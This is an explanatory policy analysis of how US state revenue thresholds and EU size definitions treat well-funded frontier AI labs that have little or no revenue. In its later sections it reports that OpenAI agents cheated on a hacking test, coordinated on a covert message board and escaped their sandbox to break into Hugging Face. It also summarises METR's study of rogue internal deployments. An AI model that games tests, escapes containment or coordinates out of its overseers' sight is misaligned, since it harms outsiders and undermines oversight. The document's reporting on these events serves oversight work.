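All three laws look at revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company can pass $500 million well before its duties change. Imagine a lab that crosses 10^26 operations in March 2026, begins selling in January 2027 and earns $600 million that year, at a steady $50 million a month:

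- **March 2026:** The lab is already a frontier developer, and has been since it began the training run. Its revenue for 2025 was zero, so it has only the lighter duties. SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force.
- **January 2027:** The lab releases its model and publishes the seven basic facts. The New York and Illinois laws take effect, but the lab's revenue for 2026 was also zero.
- **End of October 2027:** Its sales for the year reach $500 million. Nothing changes.
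- **January 1, 2028:** The preceding year's revenue is now $600 million, and the lab becomes a large frontier developer.

The lab is not required to have a safety framework until about 22 months after it crosses the compute threshold. Only its own staff use its frontier model for the first ten of those months, and it has paying customers for the remaining twelve.

The date of the first sale greatly affects when a lab becomes large. If the lab had started selling in July 2027 at the same monthly rate, it would have earned $300 million that year and remained below the threshold throughout 2028. It would have become large in January 2029, almost three years after it crossed 10^26 operations.

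Some duties begin as soon as the lab becomes large, and others begin later. California has no grace period for the framework. New York and Illinois prohibit a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed its disclosure statement. In Illinois, the duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, which is March 31, 2028 in the first version of the example. The lab does not have to add risk summaries to its transparency report on the 2027 model until it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of the old one.

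The delay also applies when revenue falls. A developer whose revenue collapses still counts as large until the end of the following year, though this does little to help a regulator worried about a growing lab.

SSI could count as large in January 2028 at the earliest, and only if its first product earned more than $500 million in 2027. FutureSearch's forecasts for the end of 2027 suggest that neither Thinking Machines nor Reflection will count as large before January 2029. Its median forecast for Thinking Machines is below the threshold, and so is the top of its range for Reflection.

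Money from investors does not count toward the thresholds, because it is not revenue under ordinary accounting. Interest on that money is less clear, because none of the laws defines gross revenue. A company would normally report interest separately from sales, but a state could argue that "gross" includes both. Even then, at 4 percent interest, a lab would need $12.5 billion in the bank to earn $500 million a year. That is more than the highest figure for what SSI has raised, and SSI has already spent some of that.

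### Rich parents and rich investors

A lab can also count as large because of another company's revenue, since the laws combine a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. Control can be indirect, so a parent cannot avoid the rule by placing a holding company between itself and the lab.

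Google DeepMind, for example, would be above the threshold even without customers of its own, because Alphabet controls it. So would a new lab whose founder also controlled a separate, profitable company. In both cases the developer has the light set of duties only if the whole group earns $500 million or less.

A shareholder counts as an affiliate only if it controls the company. The state laws do not define control, but federal securities rules, which define an affiliate in a very similar way, describe it as the power to direct a company's management and policies. An investor with most of the votes usually has that power, while one with a few percent usually does not. Nvidia's $800 million stake in Reflection would be about 3 percent of the company at its March valuation. Alphabet and Nvidia both own shares in SSI, but nothing public suggests that either controls it.

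For legal purposes, a lab's revenue doesn't include that of minority investors who don't control it, however rich or numerous they are. Ten companies, each with $100 billion in revenue, could own a tenth of a lab apiece, and if none controlled it, only the lab's own sales would count. A state might argue that an investor had gained control by contract, for instance through veto rights over major decisions, but it would have trouble proving this because private companies rarely publish such agreements. New York and Illinois do require private developers to name every owner of 5 percent or more, but only in the disclosure statement that large frontier developers file.

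If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, Nvidia's revenue would count toward Reflection's total, and Reflection would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. This probably would not be delayed until the next January, because the laws count the preceding year's revenue of a developer and its affiliates, which most naturally means its current affiliates. A lawyer could argue that only companies that were already affiliates in that year should count.

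An acqui-hire, in which Nvidia took only Reflection's staff and technology, could have a different result because Reflection might never become Nvidia's affiliate. Nvidia would be responsible for any frontier model it later trained itself. The laws are less clear about a finished model it acquired, because they define a frontier developer as whoever trained the model. The RAISE Act of June 2025 transferred a large developer's duties to anyone who acquired full rights to its model, but the amended law has no equivalent clause.

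## Why do lawmakers choose revenue, and does the reasoning hold for a well-funded lab?

Lawmakers chose revenue mainly to spare small companies compliance costs. That makes sense for a startup with little money, but a lab with $1 billion from investors could probably meet the heavier duties for well under 1 percent of that sum. The better arguments for exempting such a lab are about competition and the demands on a small staff's time.

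### The argument for revenue

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Copying California's threshold had a practical advantage for New York and Illinois, since a developer active in all three states can check its status with a single number.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published a fuller case seven weeks before the committee's hearing. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) want to protect what they call "Little Tech" from rules meant for large platforms. They argue that compliance takes money and staff away from building products, which hurts a startup more than a company with thousands of employees. If enough startups give up, they argue, a few large companies will control the market.

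They argue that thresholds based on development costs fail to protect startups, because a startup must spend heavily to build a competitive model. These costs are also hard to assign when several companies contribute to one model. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model that cost another $40 million, it is unclear whether the result cost $10 million or $50 million. Their extreme example is a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but including all the related research at both companies might bring the total close to $1 billion.

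Revenue avoids this problem, because a company can add up its sales without working out who paid for which stage of training. Appenzeller and Perault also treat revenue as evidence of success in the market, and reason that a company with enough of it can pay for lawyers and accountants. They would set the threshold very high. Their examples include a Texas proposal at $100 billion, 200 times the figure the states adopted, and a $550 billion cutoff from a federal bill on competition among online platforms.

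Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has money at stake. It invested in Safe Superintelligence's all-cash first round, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). It also led Thinking Machines' $2 billion round, as Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported less than four weeks after the post on thresholds. Reuters noted that Thinking Machines had no revenue or products at the time. A revenue threshold therefore helps companies that the firm partly owns. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the post's stated aim is to protect "startups with limited resources", and a company that has just raised $2 billion is hard to describe that way.

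### Revenue as a measure of resources

A lab can pay a lawyer with investors' money as easily as with customers' money. Appenzeller and Perault come close to this point when they warn that even substantial revenue can be a misleading guide to what an AI company can afford, because training costs so much. They are concerned that revenue can overstate a company's resources, but it can also understate them, as it does for SSI, which has no sales and about $8 billion in funding.

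Revenue does have real advantages as a number. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 told the attorney general what to consider when updating the definition of a large developer, including three practical questions:

- Can a developer tell before training whether the law will cover it?
- Is the answer simple to work out?
- Can outsiders verify it?

Revenue does well on the first two, because a company knows last year's sales before it starts training. It does worse on the third, since private labs rarely publish accounts. Although revenue is clear and easy to calculate, a pre-revenue lab's sales do not show whether it is one of the "well-resourced" developers that legislators had in mind.

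Success in the market also comes late. Daniel Gross, then SSI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that the company would spend "a couple of years doing R&D on our product" before selling it. During those years a lab can train a frontier model, test it and use it internally, which are the activities a safety framework is supposed to govern. Revenue stays at zero until the first sale, so it cannot help a regulator judge whether an unsold model is dangerous.

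The argument about shared training costs is stronger, but the state laws only partly reflect it. They still count training compute, including fine-tuning, so a startup that adapts someone else's model may have to work out whose compute counts. The answer matters less with the revenue threshold, because a startup with low sales has only the lighter duties either way.

A revenue threshold only decides which companies have duties under a law. The duties still concern how those companies test and protect their models, so the law still regulates building AI rather than using it, contrary to what Appenzeller and Perault suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, argues that laws on use can be just as burdensome for business as laws on development, and often more so.

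### What compliance would cost

There seems to be no published cost estimate for SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or the final EU code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The closest figures are rough and come from earlier drafts and a similar federal proposal.

The US Department of Commerce made the lowest estimate, for a rule it proposed under President Biden's executive order. The rule would have required developers of advanced models to report to the department every three months, which it expected to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) recounts that industry groups called this far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Official paperwork estimates are often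 poor, and Rinehart cites a federal review that found one too low by as much as $270 million.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) also estimates how long compliance would take in New York. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, asked several chatbots to read the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act and guess the hours required. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Rinehart described the bill as requiring regular outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it, so the answers may be somewhat high for the final version. The answers also aren't based on measurements from companies that have complied.

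The most detailed estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which covers the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, then the strictest version under negotiation. The Future Society is a nonprofit that wanted strict rules, so it had a reason to find them cheap. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it counted three costs:

- about €644,000 for five extra employees to spend just over five months on internal testing;
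- about €410,000 for an outside evaluation;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

These add up to about €1.4 million per model, or 0.07 percent of the roughly €2 billion that The Future Society estimated a developer would have to invest. That estimate is much higher than the cost of renting chips for one training run because it includes buying the hardware and paying staff for a year.

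The table compares these estimates with a $1 billion funding round. It converts hours into dollars at $395 an hour, which is what contract software engineers charge and the highest rate in Rinehart's cost article. It converts euros at about $1.09 each, the rate in late 2023.

| Rule and source of the estimate | Estimated cost for one company | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule, official estimate in Rinehart | 333 hours a year, or about $130,000 | 0.01% |
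| Same rule, payments executive quoted by Rinehart | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | 0.06% to 0.08% |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version, chatbots' estimates in Rinehart | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about $420,000 to $1.1 million | 0.04% to 0.11% |
| EU Parliament's draft, The Future Society | €1.4 million per model, or about $1.5 million | 0.15% |

Critics and supporters of regulation all put the cost below 0.2 percent of the funding round. Even if the true cost were five times their highest figure, it would still be less than 1 percent.

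*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for an AI system or model and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. Those estimates cover AI projects in general, including cheap ones for which €400,000 is a large share of the budget. Nothing suggests that compliance costs rise in step with spending on chips, so a lab with a $1 billion budget would not necessarily pay 17 percent of it, or $170 million, to comply.

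The estimates leave out the cost of Illinois's annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls "a significant new obligation". No one yet knows what auditors will charge. The estimates also leave out the cost of delay, which could be far higher. None of the state laws makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model, but a developer's own framework might require it to hold a model back until it has fixed a problem. That would be expensive for a lab like Reflection, which pays $150 million a month for computing. But such a delay would mean that the lab had found a serious risk, and lawmakers presumably want it to wait in that case.

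It is also unclear how much of the work labs already do. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) quotes an industry group, CCIA, calling the final EU code "a disproportionate burden". Caroli and Uuk (2025) reply in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that the code's strictest parts apply to only a handful of companies and largely match what leading developers do anyway. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Their point about existing practice applies better to OpenAI or Google than to a new lab, which may have no safety procedures to build on.

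Thinking Machines Lab shows that a new company can set up safety testing and EU compliance work before it has much revenue. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company's staff and outside testers checked before release whether Inkling could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The company also tested versions altered to refuse fewer requests, to see what the model could do without its safeguards, and checked for strategic deception and sabotage. For the EU, it published a *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) and appointed a representative there. The model card is too brief for outsiders to judge how thorough the tests were, but the company could evidently pay for them.

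### The argument for exempting funded labs

Money from investors runs out, whereas a successful product brings in more every month. Training frontier models is also getting more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, estimates that current frontier training programs cost hundreds of millions of dollars and projects a cost of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A lab with $1 billion might therefore be able to fund only one serious attempt at a frontier model, or not even that. But as training costs rise, compliance costs become smaller by comparison. The highest compliance estimate in the table, $1.5 million, would pay for about seven hours of Reflection's computing contract with SpaceX.

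Fixed compliance costs are a better reason for concern, since they take a larger share of a small company's budget. In The Future Society's figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations needs about one thirty-third of the investment of a model trained with 10^26, but bringing it into compliance costs more than half as much. Smaller developers would be right to object to a rule that imposed these costs on them, but the compute threshold in the state laws already exempts them.

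A very small lab is more likely to be short of people than money. If SSI had to assign five of its 33 employees to internal testing for five months, as The Future Society assumes, it would lose 15 percent of its staff for that time. It could hire five more people instead, but someone would have to manage them, and a secretive company might not want to share its research with them. The same work would occupy a tiny share of the staff at a competitor with thousands of employees. The loss of staff time seems to be the most serious burden of compliance for SSI, though it matters much less for Reflection, which has about 230 employees.

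The burden could also grow as more states pass laws. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's limited scope but warns that five or ten more states with their own definitions would make compliance much harder. It also criticizes the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which a large developer must file even when nothing has changed. If ten states each added $1.5 million in costs, the total would be $15 million, or 1.5 percent of a $1 billion funding round. A lab could still afford that, but it would have more reason to question whether the reports are useful.

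Competition may bring safety benefits too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a few large companies dominate the market for frontier models, so a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt hospitals and banks at the same time. A lawmaker who worries about this might accept less information from new labs if that meant having more of them. But the exemption is unlikely to produce more labs, because a cost of around 0.1 percent would probably not deter investors, and the price of chips keeps out far more competitors.

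Finally, the exemption may not matter much yet, because few labs with little or no revenue may have trained a frontier model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives enough detail for an estimate. Engineers usually assume that, for every token (a small piece of training data), training takes about six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses at each step). Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its initial training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a tenth of the states' threshold. The estimate for Reflection's Beam was about a quarter of the threshold, and SSI's total is unknown.

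If none of these labs has crossed 10^26 operations, no dangerous model is exempt from the heavier duties today because of the revenue threshold. The threshold isn't saving the labs money either. Without it, they would have no new duties until one of them began training a frontier model, and by then that lab would be spending at least about $70 million on the training run alone.

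## Does a lab that sells no product pose less catastrophic risk?

A lab with no product poses less risk of misuse by the public, who cannot use its model to build a weapon or attack a computer network. But someone could still steal the model, or the lab could lose control of it, long before the first sale. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never intended to release helped break into another company's computers.

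If selling no product made a lab much safer, that would justify the revenue threshold's exemption for pre-revenue labs, whether or not legislators had that reason in mind.

### Which risks need customers

Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs access to the model. SSI has never offered one to the public, so it currently poses almost no risk of this kind. But a lab can have users without having revenue. Reflection has probably earned very little from Beam, yet anyone can download it, try to remove its safeguards and run it in private, and Reflection cannot take it back. The same goes for Thinking Machines' Inkling. A revenue test still puts both labs in the same class as SSI.

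A lab with no customers can still have its model stolen. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer watching. Having no product reduces this risk somewhat, because a company that serves millions of people keeps copies of its model in many data centers, while a lab that uses a model only for research can keep it in one or two. But a spy has more reason to steal a secret model than one that anybody can rent. For a lab that publishes its weights, theft matters only between training and release.

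A model can also escape its developer's control even if the developer has no customers. It needs computers to run on and a network to act through, and a lab provides both when it tests a model or uses it to write code. SSI probably runs fewer copies of its models than OpenAI does, which would leave fewer chances for something to go wrong. The main reason is that SSI has fewer chips, not that it has no customers. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that competitors use much of their computing power to serve customers, so SSI's research computing is closer to theirs than its fundraising suggests. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised by then.

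A lab could also use its model to speed up its own AI research. In the same interview, Patel described an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, becomes as good as its makers at machine learning research, and then improves itself. The danger is that the model's abilities could outgrow the lab's safeguards before anyone outside knew. Self-improvement alone would not be a catastrophe or meet the state laws' definition of one. A lab with such a model might prefer not to sell it, because competitors could use it too.

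Patel also described a way for an AI to become extremely powerful that does depend on customers. Copies of one model could work in many jobs, learn from each and combine what they had learned, which human workers cannot do. A lab that kept its model in-house would avoid this risk, at least until it released it.

Holding a model back increases the risk from a sudden first release. When a company releases a slightly stronger model every few months, users find faults while the models are still fairly weak, and governments and security teams have time to adapt. Patel compared this to aircraft and the Linux operating system, which became safer mostly because engineers fixed failures that appeared in use. Sutskever answered that SSI would release its system gradually under any plan, and that the only question was what to release first. Gradual release would help, but if the first version is already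 very powerful, people will have had no practice with weaker ones from the same lab.

### Safe Superintelligence's strategy

SSI has built its whole strategy on staying out of the market. On its website, SSI promises no distraction from "product cycles" and says its business model insulates safety from "short-term commercial pressures". Companies with products do face these pressures. They may rush a release to beat a competitor, keep a faulty model running because customers like it, or have researchers spend their time on features instead of safety.

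But a lab without a product doesn't necessarily work slowly. In the same statement, SSI says it plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping its safety work ahead. It also has investors to satisfy, and in August 2026 Globes reported that some were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product.

Sutskever has become less sure of the strategy. The original plan was a "straight shot": SSI would build superintelligence without selling weaker systems along the way. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever said "Maybe". He still saw merit in avoiding what he called the "rat race", which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence might take a long time to arrive and because it would be valuable for the world to see powerful AI at work.

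Later in the interview, he said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI in stages and ahead of time, because people, including most who work in the field, find it very hard to imagine a powerful AI from a description. He added that this change of mind might affect the company's plans.

There has been no public sign of that so far. The joint announcement of Nvidia's investment, which NVIDIA (2026) published in July, still called SSI a straight-shot lab with a single product. A month later Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first language model within days, according to Globes. But FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found no model, product or research paper from the company as of November 14, and gave it a 5 percent chance of showing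 anything by the end of the year.

Sutskever's argument about commercial pressure is plausible, but outsiders can't check whether SSI has used its freedom from that pressure well. The company has not published any safety research or explained how it tests its models. A lab could use the time it saves on products to make its models safer, or only to make them more capable.

### Less outside scrutiny

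*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most independent assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Researchers can download Inkling or Beam and test for dangerous abilities without asking permission, but they can't do this with SSI's work. Nvidia is the only outside organization known to have seen that research closely. It was deciding whether to invest and wanted to sell SSI chips, so it may have paid little attention to safety.

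Brundage and colleagues argue that harm can arise even when a company never offers a model to outsiders. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally, how it protects its models from theft and how its managers make safety decisions. Their definition of frontier AI covers systems no more than a year behind the best, so a lab's sales would not affect whether it needed an audit. The definition would be hard to apply to SSI, though, because nobody outside the company can compare its unreleased systems with the best.

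A small staff may also have trouble protecting a valuable model. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) says that SSI employs roughly 50 people, and Globes says over 50. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one security specialist on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, or about 8 percent of a staff of 50.

SSI has the money to pay a security firm or its cloud provider to do part of this work. Being small also helps in some ways, because fewer employees can leak or steal the model, there are fewer systems to protect, and a researcher who notices something strange can tell the chief executive the same day. The number of people SSI has working on security is not public.

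### Research on AI used inside the labs

The most direct evidence about internal use comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in their own work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models write out before they act. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and an exercise at Anthropic where testers probed for weaknesses. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

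METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without any human knowing about it or allowing it. It divided the question into three parts, much as a detective would:

- **Means:** What harmful things are the agents able to do?
- **Motive:** Might they try to do them?
- **Opportunity:** Would the company's security and monitoring let them succeed?

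METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the AI agents it studied plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected agents to become much harder to stop in the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

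The study was voluntary, and METR acknowledges that this weakened it. Any company could have dropped out without the public knowing, and each could remove confidential details about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor central to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. These compromises make the report more likely to understate problems than to exaggerate them.

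None of the three labs participated, so the findings apply to them only indirectly. If SSI has agents as capable as those METR tested, it faces the same problem of keeping them under control, and it might do so better or worse than a large company. The state laws would not help anyone find out, because they require regular reports on internal use only from large frontier developers.

### The Hugging Face incident

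On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI system had broken into its internal network over a weekend. The system had accessed some internal data sets and several login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with the public models and data it hosts. Its staff reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell whose AI was responsible.

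Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another, which carried out most of the attack, was a research prototype for internal use only. The test environment was not supposed to give the models direct access to the internet, but they found previously unknown flaws in the software around them and got out.

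The models were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these unsolved problems improvised a message board to ask each other for help, although most of them were supposed to be working alone. Of the problems the agents discussed there, 93 percent were unsolved ones. Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers.

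Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They kept going because they believed OpenAI would also check how they had found it. That belief was wrong, so the break-in did not improve their scores. A few agents declined to take part after describing the activity as unethical in their written reasoning.

OpenAI was slow to notice the problem. The first message on an improvised message board dates from May 12, during an earlier training run, and one team saw such messages and unauthorized internet access in late May. But the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board, and testing soon resumed. OpenAI's security system raised the alarm on July 19, almost ten weeks after the first message and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident.

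This is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders without having any customers. OpenAI had no plans to sell the prototype, and Hugging Face had not agreed to any test. But the harm was far short of a catastrophe. Neither company reported injuries, and nothing in their accounts suggests damage near the $1 billion in the state laws' definition.

The incident is also a reason to think that products can make a lab safer. OpenAI had built protections for its customers, including software that reviews a model's actions before they take effect, but did not use them in these tests. When it later tried similar hacking problems with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI could extend its existing protections to its internal work, while a lab that has never served the public might have to build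 them from scratch and would have had no customers pushing it to do so.

But OpenAI is a poor stand-in for a lab like SSI. It has popular products, thousands of employees and enough computing power to run many agents at once. It also suspects that the agents learned to communicate from training that taught other agents to work in teams, and a smaller lab may not do that kind of training. With fewer tests running, SSI's staff might have noticed the messages sooner, and a warning would have passed through fewer layers of management. However, OpenAI missed the signs despite its large security operation. Its revenue was also well above California's threshold, so the heavier duties that apply above that threshold did not prevent the incident either.

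Most of these details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the story looked. Three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices checking part of the account (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, which include most of the attack on Hugging Face but not the warning signs in May.

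Similar problems have occurred elsewhere on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which major developers' agents faked results, got out of a test environment or worked against what their users wanted. These cases don't show that smaller labs have fewer problems of this kind. If an unreleased model at SSI broke out of a test and did no damage outside the company, the public would probably never hear of it.

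### How capable the labs' models are

A lab can pose these risks only if it has a model capable of causing serious harm. A pre-revenue lab that has spent its money on salaries and small experiments has little worth stealing, and its models could not break into a well-defended network.

Thinking Machines and Reflection do not seem to have released anything very dangerous. Both Inkling and Beam probably fell well short of the states' compute threshold, and Beam ranked well behind the best open models. Someone planning an attack could already download a stronger model from another company, so these two models add little to the danger. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It then turned to an open-weight model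 that it could run on its own computers.

However, both labs plan to build more powerful models and will have them in-house for some time before releasing them. OpenAI expects that many other developers' models, including open ones, will soon be able to do what its own did in July.

SSI is harder to judge. In the July announcement, Sutskever said that the company had research "worthy of scaling up" and that access to a large Nvidia computer would let it do so. That suggests SSI had not yet trained a very large model. If so, the risk from its models was probably low in the summer of 2026 and could rise quickly over the following year as the lab's computing power increases tenfold. But this inference rests on one sentence in a press release, and a new training method could produce a very capable model with less computing power than usual.

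For most labs, low sales are some evidence that the technology is not yet dangerous. A company with one of the world's best models can usually find customers, so if Reflection earns almost nothing, its models are probably behind the leaders. This reasoning doesn't apply to SSI, because it has chosen not to sell. SSI would report no revenue whether its research had failed or it had built the world's most capable model and was using it only internally.

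## How do headcount tests and the European definition of a small business treat these labs?

On current figures, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI would both count as small or medium-sized businesses under EU law. Thinking Machines may too, depending on its headcount, which is not public. The EU's definition considers staff, sales and assets, but a company with few employees and low sales can qualify even if it has billions of euros in the bank. Qualifying matters less than falling below the revenue threshold does in California, because the EU's AI Act places its main safety duties on companies of any size.

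### The EU definition of an SME

EU laws and aid programs generally take their definition of an SME (a small or medium-sized enterprise) from the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003). To qualify, a company must have fewer than 250 employees and either an annual turnover (revenue) of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. The balance sheet total is the recorded value of everything the company owns, including its cash.

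The Recommendation also sets lower ceilings for small and micro enterprises. In 2025, the Commission added the small mid-cap category for companies that have outgrown SME status. For each category in the table, a company must meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial ceilings.

| Category | Staff | Turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro enterprise | Fewer than 10 | €2 million | €2 million |
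| Small enterprise | Fewer than 50 | €10 million | €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | Fewer than 250 | €50 million | €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | €150 million | €129 million |

A lab with 60 employees, no turnover and €3 billion in cash is a medium-sized enterprise under the European definition. It is well below the staff limit, and it has to meet only one of the two financial ceilings. Its balance sheet is about 70 times the ceiling, but it meets the turnover ceiling because it has no turnover. With 15 fewer employees, it would be a small enterprise.

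The Commission treated headcount as the main criterion and wanted a financial measure alongside it. Turnover alone would have been unfair to wholesalers and shops, which have high sales for their size, so the Commission added the balance sheet total, which it described as reflecting "the overall wealth of a business", and let companies exceed one of the two financial ceilings. A wholesaler with €80 million in sales and few assets can therefore still be an SME. This rule also helps a lab with enormous assets and no sales, a kind of company that hardly existed in 2003.

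If companies had to meet both financial ceilings, the lab in the example would not be an SME, but it could become one as it spent its money. Accountants normally treat salaries and rented computing as expenses, so after spending nearly all of its €3 billion on training, the lab might have less than €43 million in recorded assets just when its model was most capable.

The definition does not include valuation, so SSI's $32 billion valuation would not affect its status. The EU does use market value elsewhere, to identify large online platforms.

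### Investors' staff and turnover

The Commission wanted to exclude companies that look small but belong to a powerful group, so a company may have to add an investor's figures to its own. How much it adds depends on the investor's stake:

- **Less than 25 percent, without control:** The company adds nothing.
- **25 percent or more, without control:** The investor is a "partner enterprise", and the company adds a proportional share of the investor's staff, turnover and balance sheet.
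- **Control:** The investor is a "linked enterprise", and the company adds all of its figures. Control usually means a majority of the votes, but it can also come from a right to appoint most of the board or from a contract.

If a chip maker with 30,000 employees buys 25 percent of the example lab, the lab must count 7,500 of those employees on top of its own 60, which puts it far above the SME limit. If the chip maker buys only 24 percent, the lab adds none of them. The EU rule is stricter than the US state laws, which ignore an investor's revenue unless the investor controls the lab.

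Venture capital companies, universities and institutional investors can own 25 percent or more without becoming partners, as long as they do not control the company. The Commission made this exception because it considers such investors good for new businesses. If a venture capital firm owned 40 percent of a lab, the firm's figures would therefore normally not be added to the lab's. The exception also covers business angels (individuals who regularly invest in young companies), but only if their combined investment in the company is below €1.25 million.

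Nvidia and Alphabet do not obviously fit any of the exempt categories, so the size of their stakes matters. Nvidia owns about 3 percent of Reflection. Its stake in SSI is not public, but $5 billion would have bought about 14 percent of the company if investors still valued it at $32 billion before the July deal. Even if Nvidia had also bought every share sold in SSI's April 2025 round, it would own about 19 percent. Unless Nvidia has special control rights, SSI would not add any of Nvidia's staff or sales to its own.

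Under the European definition, a founder's other companies count toward the lab's size only if the founder controls them and they operate in the same market as the lab or a neighboring one. The state laws have no such market limit, so a lab whose founder also controlled a large hotel chain could be classed as small in the EU but large in California.

### The two-year rule

A company loses SME status only after exceeding the limits in two consecutive accounting years. Reflection is the lab most likely to be affected by this rule, since it already had about 230 employees in July 2026. The EU counts part-time and part-year workers as fractions of a full-time, full-year worker, so a fast-growing company's official figure is lower than its latest headcount.

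Suppose Reflection's official headcount is 150 for 2026 and 300 for both 2027 and 2028. It would exceed the limit in 2027 but remain an SME until it closed its accounts for 2028. If its headcount fell below 250 during 2028, it might keep that status. A new company without approved accounts uses a good-faith estimate.

The same delay applies to turnover. A lab with billions in the bank cannot qualify under the balance sheet ceiling, so it would stop being an SME after two years of sales above €50 million, even with very few staff. That sales limit is roughly a tenth of the revenue at which California applies its heavier duties.

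A lab that outgrows the SME limits can become a small mid-cap. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission wanted this category to cover companies up to three times the size of an SME. A lab with 400 employees, €3 billion in cash and no sales would qualify because small mid-caps, like SMEs, need to meet only one financial ceiling. *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)*, from the trade group European Family Businesses, reports that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in June 2026 to raise the staff limit to 1,000. That deal concerns other EU laws, and the AI Act still uses the Commission's limit of 750.

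The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) also has looser rules on investors. It has the same two-year rule and the same 25 percent threshold for partners, but it treats private equity funds like venture capital funds and raises the limit for business angels to €5 million. An investment fund that controls a company need not count as linked to it if the two keep separate accounts and the fund has planned from the start how it will sell its stake. Many venture-backed labs could therefore leave out their largest investors when calculating their size.

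### Safety duties without a size exemption

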